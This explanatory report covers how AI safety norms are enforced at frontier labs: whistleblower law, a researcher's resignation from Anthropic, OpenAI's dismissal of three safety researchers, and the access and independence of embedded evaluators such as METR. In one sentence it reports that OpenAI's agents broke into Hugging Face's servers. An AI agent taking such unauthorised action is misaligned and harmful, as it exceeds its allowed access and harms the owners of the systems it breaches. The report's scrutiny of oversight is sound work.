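California's SB 53 has given some of these protections legal force since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

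The protection is narrower than the signatories wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. These employees are protected if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who posts a warning online or contacts an independent evaluator.

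Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would protect a wider group, including contractors, and would cover reports of dangers that no existing law forbids. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not make workers sign these rights away. But it too would mainly cover reports to the government or within the company.

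### A resignation at Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He considered their safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

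Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic while it was preparing to go public. Few people would give up so much for a belief they did not hold, so his warning is more credible than a signature on a statement. But his sacrifice is stronger evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. He also left the industry, so no rival gained a researcher.

The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Nobody reported that Anthropic punished him, which suggests that its senior staff can openly criticize the company's position, at least if they broadly support the company.

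The resignation's other effects are less clear. Amodei published his call for pacing four days later, but he gave other reasons for it, and the essay was long enough that he may have already been working on it. Coxon probably added to the pressure on Anthropic's leaders to explain themselves. There is no sign that his departure delayed a model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

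OpenAI repeated on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what information the three researchers had shared or exactly how they had broken the rules.

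The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

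Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break the rules by sending it a document, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who have annoyed it. OpenAI later signed an agreement with METR, which counts against the idea that it objected to any contact with evaluators, but a company that wanted to control that contact more tightly would also be likely to sign one. The messages, the relevant policies and the record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches might settle the matter, but the public doesn't have access to them.

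The three also feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. People avoid whatever they think led to the punishment, and if they don't know exactly what was forbidden, it is safest to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing the confidential material by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and whom to ask when unsure.

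No one outside OpenAI has the evidence to tell whether staff have become less willing to raise concerns. Comparing how many they raised before and after October would help, though a fall could also mean they had less to complain about.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Embedded evaluators could give worried employees someone legitimate to talk to, which the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's edited embryos did not have. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese account of the terms, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

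Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level see only what a narrow study requires and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level, which also lets it see how Anthropic trains its models and operates its safeguards. METR's embedded team must not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

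In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table includes the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks because Anthropic compares its arrangement to them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Resident examiners at large American banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team, except customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Broad access under banking law |
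| Publication | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays | Findings mostly confidential |
| Redaction | Only in agreed categories, but Anthropic decides what falls in them | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Regulator receives the full findings |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, since its participation is voluntary | OpenAI, since its participation is voluntary | The regulator, not the bank |
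| Power to punish | None | None | Regulator can fine or restrict the bank |

METR differs from a bank examiner in that it can tell the public a great deal but has no power to make Anthropic change. Bank examiners can rarely disclose what they find, but their agency can force a bank to act on it. Inspectors in the American nuclear industry also work mostly in private and are backed by a regulator.

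Anthropic's final say over redactions is a significant weakness, although METR can disclose that it had to remove something and describe the access it actually had. Readers then know that evidence is missing, even if they can't tell what it would show. OpenAI's right to request a delay could matter more in a fast-moving field, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release.

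### How independent the evaluators are

Four days after Amodei promised to admit evaluators, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company socially, and without any authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that the research center it works from hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be, conflicts of interest would probably force it to withdraw. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

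METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team of that size can examine one question well, but it can't follow everything that happens at a company like Anthropic.

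METR takes no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, is less independent because Anthropic pays it directly. This fits poorly with Anthropic's view that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Anthropic says it would prefer evaluators to be paid from a pooled fund or by government, but neither arrangement exists yet.

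METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its social connections are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR also compared the public report with the private version. The public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

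Anthropic's public wording was consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only somebody with access to both versions could have pointed this out. An evaluator merely protecting Anthropic would probably have kept quiet, but METR hasn't yet had to say that a company was taking an unacceptable risk, which would test its independence much more.

METR's separate report on Anthropic's research speed is heavily redacted. METR explains that this was possible because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The October terms allow redactions only in agreed categories, and later reports will show whether this lets readers see more of the evidence.

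Evaluators can also change what a company tells the public. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in a pilot that began in February 2026. An evaluator that works in several companies could confirm to each that the others are keeping an agreement, which no company's own staff can do.

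### Which of these cost a company anything

The ratings below are judgments about how much a company would lose by breaking a norm of caution, based on the cases above.

| Means of enforcement | Does it make a breach visible? | Does it cost the company much? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest or threatened departure by many staff | Yes | Yes, while they stay united and hard to replace |
| Resignation by one researcher | Often | Rarely, unless others follow |
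| Public disclosure by former staff | Yes | Sometimes, if it makes hiring harder |
| Whistleblower law | To the authorities, if someone reports | Mainly if the company retaliates or the authorities act on the report |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within the limits on access and redaction | Not directly |

Collective action by staff is the only method that has clearly imposed a large penalty without help from a government or customers, and researchers have not yet used it to delay a frontier model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees asked for ways to slow AI development, but they did not threaten to stop work. If a few hundred of them at each company made that threat together, they could probably force a delay. They would need to agree on what should trigger the threat, though, and those who joined early might lose their jobs without achieving anything.

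Individuals currently bear most of the burden of enforcement. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, Coxon gave up his equity, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs, whichever account of their dismissal is correct. When a norm depends on such sacrifices, some violations will go unchallenged because many employees who see a problem will decide not to risk their money or jobs.

Exposing a company's conduct can still hurt it if the information reaches someone with power over the company. A finding that a developer had crossed its own threshold could lead a large customer to cancel a contract, or help California show that the company had violated its safety framework. Governments could also discourage companies from removing evaluators. Listed American companies have to announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI evaluators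 would alert investors and regulators when a company dropped an inconvenient evaluator.

Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such support would make it harder for companies to remove evaluators or cut off their resources. Evaluators would still need a regulator, or another body that companies can't ignore, to act on their findings.
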